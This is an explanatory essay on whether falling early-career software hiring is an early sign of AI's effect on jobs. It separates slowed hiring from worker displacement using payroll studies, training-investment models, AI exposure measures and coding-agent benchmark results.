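# Early-career software hiring as an early sign of AI's effect on jobs, and how to tell slowed hiring from displacement

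## The question and the terms it needs

Early-career software hiring is the recruitment of programmers in their first working years. Economists watch it because AI's effect on employment may show up there first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked millions of US workers month by month through the records of ADP, a large payroll company. It compared 22 to 25 year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI with the same age group in less exposed occupations, starting from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2026, employment in the highly exposed group was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed group. No comparable gap opened among older workers.

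Software developers are in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly from ADP data, has a separate chart for them. It shows large declines in employment at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next age groups, and growth among older developers.

The 19% is a kept-pace shortfall, the gap between a group's employment and the level it would have reached had it grown at the same rate as a comparison group's. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared the two most exposed with the other three. If *E* is young workers' employment in the exposed occupations as a multiple of its November 2022 level, and *L* is the same multiple for the less exposed ones, the shortfall is 1 − *E*/*L*. It grows when exposed employment falls or less exposed employment rises. Both happened,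 so young workers' employment in the exposed occupations fell by less than 19%.

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do, or how much of that work people already use AI for. Because the estimate applies to the whole occupation, a 23-year-old programmer counts as exposed even at a firm that has never bought an AI tool.

Comparing against the less exposed occupations also assumes that they show the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the cause under study. The three economists present their figures as descriptive, not as an estimate of what AI did. This leaves open whether AI caused the gap, and whether the gap consists of young people losing jobs or never getting them. Stating the second question precisely takes some vocabulary.

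### Headcount, hires and separations

Headcount, or the employment stock, is the number of people employed at a given moment. The *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, a monthly Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of US employers, counts everyone who worked or received pay during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. A hire is the start of a job at an employer, and a separation is the end of one for any reason. The Bureau sorts separations into quits, "layoffs and discharges", and other separations (retirements, deaths, disability and transfers to other sites). "Layoffs and discharges" includes people fired for poor work and seasonal staff whose season is over, as well as people whose posts the employer cut.

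One identity ties the three terms together:

change in headcount = hires − separations

Hires and separations are usually both much larger than the difference between them. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026) for November 2025, each came to 5.1 million, so total headcount stayed about the same.

The identity also explains why a fall in headcount is ambiguous. A team that shrinks from 50 developers to 45 may have dismissed five people, or it may have let five leave without replacing them. According to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of employment flows, different employer responses can produce the same employment stock but have different implications for workers' risk and for training. Entry jobs provide training and a route to promotion as well as a wage. A developer dismissed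 after two years keeps what they learned, while an applicant whom no firm hires never gets that training.

For an age group, the identity needs extra terms because people age into and out of the group. A developer who turns 26 leaves the 22-to-25 group without leaving the job, and someone who turns 22 while employed as a developer joins it without being hired. A firm that wants a steady number of young developers therefore has to keep hiring them, even if nobody quits. Moves between occupations also change the count. When a junior developer becomes a senior one, the number of juniors falls, but the Bureau does not count a promotion within the same workplace as a hire or a separation.

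Most studies count people aged 22 to 25 as early-career workers, meaning those in the first years of a career. Research built on the Census Bureau's job records uses 22 to 24 because that is one of the age bands in which the Bureau publishes the records.

A backfill is a hire that replaces someone who has left. Official statistics have a near equivalent called replacement hires. Walton (2014), in the Census Bureau training guide *Quarterly Workforce Indicators*, defines these as the hires in a quarter beyond the number by which a workplace grew. If a workplace of 100 people loses ten and hires ten, it has not grown and has made ten replacement hires. The formula does not account for what those people do. If all ten leavers were beginners and all ten new hires were senior, the figure would still be ten, even though the ten entry-level posts had gone.

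Slowed hiring means fewer hires than there would otherwise have been, with no rise in dismissals. A company that would have added twenty developers but adds five has slowed its hiring even though its headcount grows, so "fewer hires", "fewer jobs" and "lost jobs" are three separate claims. Job openings are also distinct from hires, because an employer can have an opening and hire nobody. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts an opening only if a specific position exists, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside.

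### Two meanings of displacement

"Displacement" causes more confusion in this debate than any other word, because two groups of specialists use it for different things.

Economists who study automation apply the term "displacement" to tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, each done by either people or capital, including machines and software. Making a shirt, for example, involves tasks such as design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. Their model orders tasks along a line of length one, from *N* − 1 to *N*, with people's advantage over machines greatest at the top end. Capital does every task up to a threshold *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, people's share of the tasks is *N* − *I*, which is also labour's share of income. Automation raises *I*, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call people's resulting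 loss of tasks the displacement effect.

Suppose people do 40% of tasks and a new technology takes over a quarter of those, so that labour's share falls to 30%. Total pay equals the value of output multiplied by labour's share, so output would have to grow by a third to keep total pay the same. Automation does raise output by doing tasks more cheaply, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. New kinds of work raise *N* and bring tasks back to people, which they call the reinstatement effect. Whether demand for labour ends up higher or lower depends on the sizes of these two effects and of the initial loss of tasks.

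All of this can happen without anyone losing a job. The model gives a total wage bill, and Acemoglu and Restrepo leave open how a change in that bill divides between lower pay and fewer workers. The model also doesn't cover whether a fall in the number of workers would come through hires or separations. Even so, elsewhere in the same paper they write that farm machinery "displaced agricultural workers in large numbers", using "displaced" in a sense closer to its everyday meaning.

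Labour statisticians define displacement by what happened to the worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), which draws on a household survey run every two years since 1984, defines a displaced worker as someone aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, because there was not enough work, or because the employer abolished the position or shift. The Bureau counted 7.4 million displaced workers for 2023 to 2025. Its analysis concentrates on the 3.3 million who had held the job for at least three years, a condition that few 23-year-olds can meet. The bigger limitation here is that the count leaves out graduates whom nobody hired, however much work AI took over, because they had no job to lose.

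Using two terms is therefore safest. Task displacement is the transfer of a task from people to machines, whether or not anyone loses a job. Worker displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs the work that person did. In the title of the Stanford team's summary of its results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), "displacement" means worker displacement, and the finding is compatible with a good deal of task displacement.

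Some cases at an imaginary software firm:

| What happens | Headcount | Task displacement | Worker displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A junior developer quits and the firm hires another | Unchanged | No | No |
| A junior developer quits; the firm leaves the post empty because AI now does the bug fixes | One fewer | Yes | No |
| A junior developer quits; the firm leaves the post empty because borrowing has become expensive | One fewer | No | No |
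| AI takes over the bug fixes and the developer moves to other work | Unchanged | Yes | No |
| The firm dismisses a developer because AI now does the bug fixes | One fewer | Yes | Yes |
| The firm dismisses a developer because it has closed a product line | One fewer | No | Yes |

Slowed hiring can thus reflect task displacement without worker displacement, or neither. Payroll records don't show whether a job went unfilled because of AI or because of interest rates.

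### The argument

The case for expecting AI's effect to show first among beginners in software rests on four premises.

1. A new developer costs an employer more than he or she yields at first.
2. AI does cheaply the work by which beginners have earned their keep.
3. Software uses AI earlier and more heavily than other occupations.
4. Firms cut hiring before they cut staff.

So the first effect of AI on employment should appear in early-career software hiring.

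The effect should fall on beginners because they are costly at first and AI does their work cheaply. It should appear in software because software has a head start with AI, and in hiring rather than dismissals because employers tend to cut hiring first. If employers did not cut hiring first but the other premises held, the same pressure would lead to a wave of young developers losing their jobs.

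Much of this argument comes from people in the industry. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman describe how software teams traditionally gave beginners simple bug fixes and small coding tasks, which taught them the code and the tools. They accept that beginners reduce a team's capacity at first. AI coding assistants now multiply what a senior engineer can do, while a beginner often lacks the judgement to catch an assistant's mistakes. Russinovich and Hanselman sum up the resulting incentive as "Hire seniors, automate juniors." They think firms should resist it and keep hiring beginners, because otherwise there will be no next generation of seniors. The argument is therefore about firms' incentives, and some firms may decide not to follow them.

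Developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of how AI changes junior programmers' learning and entry into work, said that companies prefer one senior with AI to several juniors, because training a junior now looks expensive compared with the output of a senior with AI. These interviews record only what developers believe about employers, and the study also notes that entry-level technology hiring began to contract before generative AI and independently of it. There is some testimony from employers that firms cut hiring first. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal, in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cite human resources executives who see AI's effect more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

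The weakest step in the argument may be the one about beginners' work. Experiments have often found that AI tools help inexperienced workers most. Mahoney and his co-authors cite one on GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, in which less experienced programmers gained more than others. If that holds in ordinary jobs, AI makes beginners useful sooner, which gives firms a reason to hire more of them. Russinovich and Hanselman expect the opposite, because they think steering and checking an AI agent takes experience that finishing a set exercise does not. Both views could be right, the first for tools that suggest code and the second for agents.

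A hiring freeze caused by AI could be temporary. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites work by Friebel and colleagues in which AI changes the number of juniors a firm wants for each senior. In that account, firms freeze hiring while they adjust, and staffing fluctuates before it settles.

The four premises also don't fully support the term "early sign." They give a reason for AI to affect beginners in software first, but not for it to affect experienced developers or accountants next. If the effect comes from the cost of training, it might be limited to people who need training.

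The conclusion is a prediction that needs testing. Hires of young developers should drop relative to both hires of older developers and hires of young people in less exposed work, while separations should not rise. The drop should also follow the spread of AI tools, so a pre-trend, meaning a difference between the compared groups that was already developing before the supposed cause arrived, would be evidence against the prediction. A fall in early-career hiring would not by itself confirm it, since expensive credit or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could cause the same fall. Researchers have begun to test the prediction inside firms as well as across occupations. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) compares how junior and experienced hiring change when companies adopt Copilot.

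## A junior hire as an investment in training

Hiring a new developer is an investment if the developer at first costs the employer more than he or she produces. The firm spends money and senior staff's time in the first year or so and hopes to earn them back later. Much of the recent theory on AI and entry-level jobs builds on the economist Gary Becker's 1960s account of such investments.

### Who pays for training

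Becker distinguished firm-specific training from general training. Firm-specific training, such as learning a company's in-house tools, raises a worker's output only at the firm that provides it. General training raises output at any employer. In software, it includes much of what a beginner needs to learn, such as how to structure code and find out why a program broke.

A firm can pay for specific training without much risk, because the worker can't sell the skill elsewhere. General training is riskier. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 turning a graduate into a competent programmer. Rivals will offer her a competent programmer's salary, and her employer has to match it or lose her. Either way, the firm doesn't get its $50,000 back. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, the economist Luis Garicano summarized Becker's conclusion that either the economy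 gets too little general training or the workers somehow pay for it themselves.

Few beginners can pay for training in cash, and borrowing is difficult because a lender can't repossess a skill. Selling a share of future earnings doesn't work well either, because people who keep less of what they earn have less reason to work. The only exception Garicano could think of was professional football, where a club that trained a player can collect a fee when another club signs him.

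Beginners have mostly covered the cost of their training by doing routine work for less than it is worth to the employer. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The fees cover the salary and pay the firm for its teaching before the associate can leave with the skills. Simple bug fixes have similarly helped cover training costs in software, though their contribution is harder to see because many software firms don't bill for a junior's hours.

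### One hire in figures

The figures below are invented. They are in thousands of dollars and ignore interest.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the junior's output | 110 | 130 | – |
| Wage | 100 | 110 | – |
| Senior staff's time spent on mentoring | 40 | 15 | – |
| Surplus | −30 | 5 | 50 |
| Chance that the junior is still there | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Surplus × chance | −30 | 4.25 | 35 |

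The last row adds up to about +9, so the firm makes the hire. Almost all of the gain comes in the third year, and there is a 30% chance that the junior will have left by then.

Now suppose AI can do some of the first-year bug fixes at almost no cost. The junior still does the same work, but it is worth 90 to the firm instead of 110. The expected return falls to about −11, so the firm doesn't hire.

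The calculation is different for a junior who has already finished the first year. The firm can't recover the 30 it has spent, so only future returns count. Year 2 brings 5. Year 3 brings 50 if she stays, and someone there in year 2 has an 82% chance (70/85) of still being there a year later. Her expected return over the two years is about 46, so the firm keeps her. AI would have to reduce that return by more than 46 before the firm gained by dismissing her, whereas a loss of just over 9 was enough to stop the next hire. A firm can therefore stop hiring juniors without dismissing the ones it has.

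The result depends on how large the return was before AI. A firm that expects a third-year surplus of 80 has a return of +30 before AI and +10 after AI cuts first-year output by 20. Some firms would therefore probably stop hiring beginners while others continued. For the firm in the table, the return after the AI cut would still be about −3 even if every junior who stayed for year 2 also stayed for year 3.

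The hire would break even again if the junior accepted 89 in the first year instead of 100. This is Becker's mechanism, and it exposes a weak point in the argument that AI's effect must show up in hiring. If starting pay can fall far enough, beginners bear the loss as lower wages and firms go on hiring them. The prediction about hiring therefore depends on starting pay being slow to fall.

### What happens to the bargain when AI does the routine work

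Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, study this exchange of work for knowledge between one master and one apprentice. They assume, as Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), that the apprentice has no money to pay for training and can't simply promise to pay later, so she pays by working for less than her output is worth. This gives the master a reason to teach slowly, passing on enough that she wants to stay but not so much that she can leave and earn an expert's income.

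In a simplified version of the model, an apprentice at some stage of her training could leave and earn *x* a year from then on, while a fully trained person earns *V*. She works unpaid during training, and the master keeps her output, which is also *x* a year. Both discount the future at rate *r*, so leaving is worth *x*/*r* to her.

She will stay for no pay only if the income she could leave with grows by at least *r* a year. The master gains by keeping her, so he teaches at exactly that pace. If he brings her up to a level *x*₀ at the start, she reaches *V* after ln(*V*/*x*₀)/*r* years. Her output grows at the same rate at which the master discounts it, so each year of her work is worth *x*₀ to him in today's money, and in total

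master's profit = *x*₀ × ln(*V*/*x*₀) / *r*

A higher *x*₀ gives him an apprentice who produces more each year but leaves sooner. His profit is greatest when *x*₀ is *V*/*e*, or about 37% of *V*, where *e* is Euler's number, about 2.718. Training then lasts 1/*r* years, which is ten years at a discount rate of 10%.

Now suppose AI can produce, alone and almost free, anything worth up to *A* a year. An apprentice below that level produces nothing the master needs, so he has to start her at *A* or higher. If *V*/*A* is greater than *e*, this makes no difference, because he would have started her above *A* anyway. If AI also makes experts more productive, *V* rises and he earns more. If *V*/*A* is less than *e*, he has to start her at *A*, which leaves him less knowledge to sell. With *V* unchanged, a ratio of 2 shortens training from ten years to about seven and cuts his profit by only 6%,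 while a ratio of 1.2 shortens training to less than two years and cuts his profit by 59%.

Apprenticeship therefore ends when the profit no longer covers the cost of taking someone on, not when the ratio drops below *e*. Garicano (2025) notes in *AI and the Future of Talent* that the risk of collapse is greatest where onboarding costs are high, and the first-year mentoring in the table above is an onboarding cost.

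Garicano and Rayo first defined the expertise leverage ratio as the value of a graduate working with AI divided by what AI produces alone. A later version of *Training in the Age of AI* divides the output of a fully trained graduate by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. The central result in both versions is that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI when the ratio is above *e*. Rayo describes a race between a floor, the level below which an apprentice adds nothing, and a ceiling, what a trained person can do with AI's help.

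Nobody knows where software stands in this race. When Epoch AI asked for evidence on the size of the ratio, Garicano had none and invited other economists to measure it. The model also assumes that AI takes over an apprentice's easiest tasks first, then the harder ones. Garicano accepted that if AI did the difficult tasks and anyone could correct its mistakes, "this would be a different world". Coding tools don't fit either case neatly, because an assistant can write a hard algorithm correctly and then misread a simple request.

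Software developers also differ from the model's unpaid apprentice because they earn full salaries from the first day. Where a salary takes up most of the value a beginner produces, the firm earns less profit from the hire, so a smaller drop in that value is enough to make the hire unprofitable.

### What mentoring costs

The table put first-year mentoring at 40 without any evidence. Firms rarely record what mentoring costs, because it comes out of the working time of people whose job is something else. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised June 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found a way to observe it among software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer.

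At this firm, colleagues must review each important code change before it goes live, and they leave written comments. The three economists collected 174,014 comments on 29,809 changes by 1,055 engineers. In 70% of reviews, the reviewer had more experience at the firm than the person who wrote the code. One manager said the firm asked senior reviewers to make reviews a learning opportunity by explaining the reasons for their suggestions.

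Some teams at headquarters sat together in one building, and others had members in two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Emanuel and her co-authors compared how feedback changed in the two groups when the pandemic closed the offices in 2020, since only the one-building teams had much closeness to lose. Before the closure, engineers on one-building teams received 23.9% more comments on each code change than those on two-building teams. The closure cut their feedback by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per change, relative to the two-building teams. Comments from people outside the team did not shift in the same way, so it is unlikely that the drop happened because the one-building teams' work needed less review after the closure.

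Beginners lost the most feedback. Engineers new to the firm lost about two more comments per change if they had been sitting with their team than if they had not. Sitting together had no detectable effect on feedback for engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm.

Young engineers also seem to have learned from the comments. After the firm began asking people to come in three days a week, young engineers whose whole team was based in one city wrote less throwaway code, meaning files that somebody deleted within six months, than those on scattered teams. The difference was 4.6 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 15% of changes. While everyone worked from home during the pandemic, engineers who had previously sat with their teams were about three percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those who had not. Skills learned earlier can explain this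 gap, but better reviewing at the time can't, because both groups were getting similar feedback.

This reduced senior engineers' own output. While the offices were open, those on one-building teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main codebase than those on two-building teams, a large loss given that engineers at the firm typically wrote about two a month. The gap disappeared when the offices closed. When the economists presented their results at the firm, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

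The 0.76 reflects more than mentoring, since people who sit together also interrupt each other for other reasons, and it doesn't convert into dollars. But it supports the premise that training beginners mainly takes up the time of senior staff, which becomes more valuable if AI multiplies what they can produce.

The same study found evidence of Becker's poaching problem. Emanuel and colleagues counted engineers as poached if they quit for a better job. During the closure, other employers poached 1.2% of engineers from one-building teams each month, against 0.9% from two-building teams, or roughly 13.5% against 10% over a year. Layoffs, firings and pay did not differ between the groups. Since pay was the same, the retailer was not rewarding the extra skill that made one-building engineers attractive to other employers. Training people well made them more likely to leave, which lowers the "chance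 that the junior is still there" in the table.

The retailer also changed whom it hired. More than half of its new engineers were under 29 before the closure and after the offices reopened, compared with fewer than a third during the closure. When training became harder, the firm hired more engineers whom other firms had already trained. AI played no part in this change, which is one reason remote work is a rival explanation for the national figures.

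### Whether AI makes beginners cheaper to train

The example assumes that AI lowers only the value of first-year output, but it might also lower the cost of mentoring. If the junior takes half of her questions to an AI assistant instead of a senior colleague, the first-year cost of mentoring falls from 40 to 20 and the expected return goes back to +9. So the hiring freeze depends on AI replacing the junior's work faster than it replaces the mentor's.

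AI also helps beginners most in work other than programming. The Brookings commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes two of the main studies. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer service agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. Novice and low-skilled agents became 34% more productive, while the productivity of the most experienced agents barely changed. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, the weakest performers gained the most from AI. In software, Garicano told Epoch AI about a field experiment by Cui and colleagues at three companies, where AI tools raised developers' productivity by over 20% and juniors gained the most.

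These results seem to make beginners a better investment, yet young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind. One explanation is that the experiments compare a junior who has AI with a junior who doesn't, while a manager with a vacancy compares a junior who has AI with a senior who has AI and no junior. A beginner who becomes a third more productive with AI can still be a poor hire if the AI can also do the work without her.

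Garicano offers a similar explanation, which distinguishes tools that make suggestions from agents that do the work. He thinks the customer service study covered the first kind and the payroll data reflect firms' use of the second. That would reconcile the findings, but the payroll records don't show which kind of AI each firm uses. In Silicon Continent, Garicano also quotes an anecdote from the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose about one technology executive, whose company had stopped hiring engineers below mid-level because coding tools could do the lower-level tasks. Mid-level jobs usually require three to seven years' experience.

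How much AI reduces the value of a beginner also depends on what the beginner does. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports an experiment in which managers read a description of entry-level tasks and said how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Willingness was 0.54 points lower, on a five-point scale, among managers who read about tasks that needed judgement and knowledge of the context than among those who read about standardised tasks. Managers may decide differently when they have real budgets to manage. Still, the result suggests that a firm can protect the value of a junior post by assigning it harder work, provided that beginners can do that work.

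### Whether beginners still learn

The calculation in which AI halves the cost of mentoring assumes that the junior ends up as skilled as before. If she gets her answers from an AI assistant and learns less, the third-year surplus shrinks. If it falls below about 37, compared with 50 in the table, the hire is no longer worthwhile, even with the saving on mentoring.

The evidence on learning is mixed. Garicano said that customer service agents seemed to learn faster with the assistant and kept some of what they had learned when it was switched off. Customer service is a favourable case, though. According to Brookings, much of the job is finding an answer that already exists, and the assistant had learned the best agents' answers. Debugging an unfamiliar system depends less on existing answers. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, consultants who used AI did about 19 percentage points worse on a task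 it couldn't solve correctly, because they followed its confident wrong answers. Firms pay senior developers in large part to spot such answers.

The Brookings commentary argues that people build this kind of judgement by working through problems unaided, making mistakes and being corrected. It concedes that an AI tutor could support that process, but says most people use the tools to get answers. It bases this on a university professor's observation of students, which is weak evidence about developers whose colleagues review their code. Garicano told Epoch AI in 2025 that he had seen no evidence on whether AI makes training people easier or harder overall.

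Enrique Ide, of IESE Business School, worries that beginners may also have less reason to learn. In the model in his paper *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice works for one expert and picks up that expert's tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can fully write down. Novices accept low wages from good experts because they will earn more later.

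In an earlier version of the paper, Ide introduced AI assistants that give any expert at least a certain level of skill. A novice who learns little can rely on the assistant later, so learning from an expert is worth less to her, and she is less willing to accept a low wage for it. Experts respond by using machines for more of the routine work, and the next generation learns less. Assistants, in this account, reduce the number of training places that beginners want, unlike ordinary automation, which reduces the number that firms offer.

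The result assumes that the assistant is opaque, so people can use its advice without learning the reasoning behind it. If novices could learn what the AI knows by working with experts who use it, the incentive to learn on the job would remain. The result also depends on whether AI keeps improving. In the model, abandoning hands-on learning does not harm growth if AI's skill grows faster than people's would have, but it does if AI improves quickly, crowds out learning and then stalls. Ide's 2026 version leaves the effect of AI that shares its expertise with novices for later work, so the result is best treated as a possibility.

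The main finding of the 2026 version is that automating more routine tasks raises output immediately and leaves every novice with a job, but some novices learn from worse teachers. The best experts have more applicants than places, and novices can't compete for those places by accepting a wage below zero. When machines take over more routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. Those the best experts no longer need go to weaker experts, who can now afford to produce.

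In Ide's formula for long-run growth, having fewer novices per expert slows growth. Output grows each generation by a factor of *n* raised to the power *θ*, where *n* is the number of novices per expert and *θ* measures how far the best experts stand above the rest. If *θ* is 0.5 and *n* falls from four to three, output grows by a factor of 1.73 per generation instead of 2. Automation can instead speed up growth if it saves experts so much time that they take on more projects and more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement of novices.

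Rough estimates with the formula in Ide's earlier version give smaller numbers. With his preferred values, automating 5% of novices' tasks lowers annual growth in output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, from a starting rate of 2%. Automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35 points. Ide describes the exercise as an illustration, not a forecast. For tracking entry-level jobs, these estimates matter less than the fact that the number of junior jobs can stay the same while the training they provide gets worse.

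Faster learning could reduce the number of juniors too. In *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) find that a rise in productivity is followed by a temporary hiring freeze, while faster learning through AI permanently lowers a firm's ratio of juniors to seniors. This may be partly because a firm that hires the same number of juniors every year has half as many at any moment if they become seniors in two years instead of four. A fall in junior headcount can therefore mean that AI is helping juniors learn faster.

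### Why firms might wait

A firm might stop hiring beginners before AI can do any of their work. The table assumes a third-year surplus of 50, but for someone hired today, the firm has to guess what a developer with two years' experience will be worth after AI has improved for two more years.

Suppose the surplus will be either 100 or 0, with equal chances, depending on whether AI makes such developers more valuable or unnecessary. The average is still 50 and first-year output is still worth 110, so hiring now has an expected return of about +9. Now suppose the firm can wait a year to hire and will know by then which case it is in. If the surplus is 100, it hires and expects to make about 44. If the surplus is 0, hiring would lose about 26, so it doesn't hire. Averaged over the two cases, waiting is worth about +22 today, compared with +9 for hiring now and 0 for never hiring.

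Uncertainty gives a firm reason to delay hiring only if the bad outcome would make the hire a mistake, which here means a surplus below about 37. If the surplus will be either 60 or 40, the firm would hire in both cases, so it learns nothing useful by waiting. The same uncertainty gives the firm no reason to dismiss its current juniors, because it has already paid their first-year costs and can keep them while it finds out more.

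Waiting also has drawbacks, since work goes undone and the firm may miss good graduates. The Brookings commentary points out that if a whole industry stops training juniors, no firm will be able to recruit experienced people later. A firm that expects this should hire now, because developers with three years' experience would become scarce and expensive. But it would still face Becker's problem, because rivals could poach the people it trains, and scarcity would give them more reason to do so.

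There is much less evidence that firms are waiting than there is reasoning for why they would. Garicano agreed when the Epoch AI interviewer suggested that a three-year-old estimate of the expertise leverage ratio would already be out of date, and that one made today soon would be too. If economists can't estimate the future value of a trained worker, employers probably can't either. That uncertainty gives firms a reason to wait, but it doesn't show that they are doing so.

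A drop in hiring is weak evidence too, because a firm that is waiting and a firm that has replaced its juniors both post fewer junior jobs. In the model by Friebel and colleagues, the freeze comes from firms adjusting their staffing to higher productivity, not from uncertainty. The managers in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* answered questions about using AI for particular tasks, so their answers don't show what they expect over the next three years. A shift towards internships and fixed-term contracts could be a sign of waiting, because they let an unsure firm take on juniors without a long commitment, while a firm that expects never to need juniors again has little reason to take on interns.

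## Why software development is exposed early

A firm deciding whether to hire a beginner has to judge how much of the beginner's work AI can do. Economists usually estimate this for whole occupations. They start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks and skills of about 1,000 occupations, and either rate the tasks or look at what people use AI for.

### Rating tasks and recording use

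Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced the most widely used ratings. They asked people, and separately GPT-4, whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model alone would do that, 0.5 if it would also need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's β is the average score of its tasks. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, has a β of 0.6.

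A high β means that AI could save a lot of time, but it doesn't predict what an employer would do with that time. If bug fixes take half as long, a firm could fix the same number of bugs with half as many people, or keep the same people and fix twice as many bugs.

Records of AI use come mainly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For its Anthropic Economic Index, Claude reads a sample of users' conversations, with privacy protections, and matches each one to the O*NET task it most resembles. The index therefore counts tasks regardless of the user's occupation, so a shop owner who asks Claude for a short program adds to the total for programming.

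In *AI and Coder Employment*, written for the Federal Reserve Board, Crane and Soto (2026) found that the two approaches disagree on about half of the employment in the most exposed fifth. Two studies of "highly exposed" young workers may therefore cover partly different groups of people. The choice of measure hardly matters for software, because both place more than 98% of coders in the top fifth.

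That agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Both measures rely on O*NET's task lists, so errors in the lists can affect both. O*NET has no programming score for software developers. Crane and Soto estimated one from the task list, and it came out fairly low because the list mostly covers work such as designing software and meeting clients. They still counted developers as coders after checking how developers describe their own duties. If the list understates how much developers code, a better list would probably raise their measured exposure.

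Neither approach separates beginners from seniors, so the claim that AI does beginners' work in particular needs other evidence.

### Coding's share of AI use

In the index's first release, from February 2025, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of Claude queries but 3.4% of US workers. Almost all of those queries were about programming. The share has stayed high as Claude has spread to other kinds of work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding made up 35% of use in February 2026. In the latest release, from June 2026, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for roughly 30% of use but 4% of US employment (Anthropic, 2026).

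Claude's usage records probably overstate coding's share of all AI use. Crane and Soto cite a study of ChatGPT in which only 4.2% of prompts on consumer plans were about programming, and they suggest that people use ChatGPT more for personal matters. If two-thirds of those prompts were personal and all the programming was for work, coding would be about 13% of work prompts, still several times coders' share of the workforce. Surveys of workers, which don't depend on any one company's records, also find the highest rates of AI use in computer and mathematical occupations.

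Developers have also changed how they use AI. They can give an instruction to an agent, which reads files, runs code and corrects its own errors until it finishes. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. It reports that the share of projects showing signs of agent activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

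### What coding agents can do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an agent completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers first estimate how long an expert takes on each task and then fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. If *t* is the expert's time, the chance of success is

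*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))

where *a* and *b* are fitted to the agent's results. The chance is one half when *a* = *b* ln *t*, so the time horizon is e^(*a*/*b*).

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. An agent still fails half of the tasks at its horizon, but an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a much higher estimated chance of fixing a bug that takes a person two hours.

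The difficulty that an hour represents varies along this scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This implies that the smallest coding jobs, including many that firms give to newcomers, came within AI's reach at nearly the same time.

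Code is also easy to check, which helps explain why AI learned to write it early. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This training works best when a computer can tell whether an answer is right. AI does worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A beginner's bug fix is usually checkable, since a computer can test whether the program now works.

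Agents appear less capable on AI companies' own projects than in METR's tests. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's 27. The gap is probably because METR prepares its tasks to have clear answers, while OpenAI's come from everyday work, with unclear instructions and missing background.

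Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring a long computing job is work a team might give its newest member, but a beginner would rarely write inference code alone because it has to be fast and fit into a large existing system.

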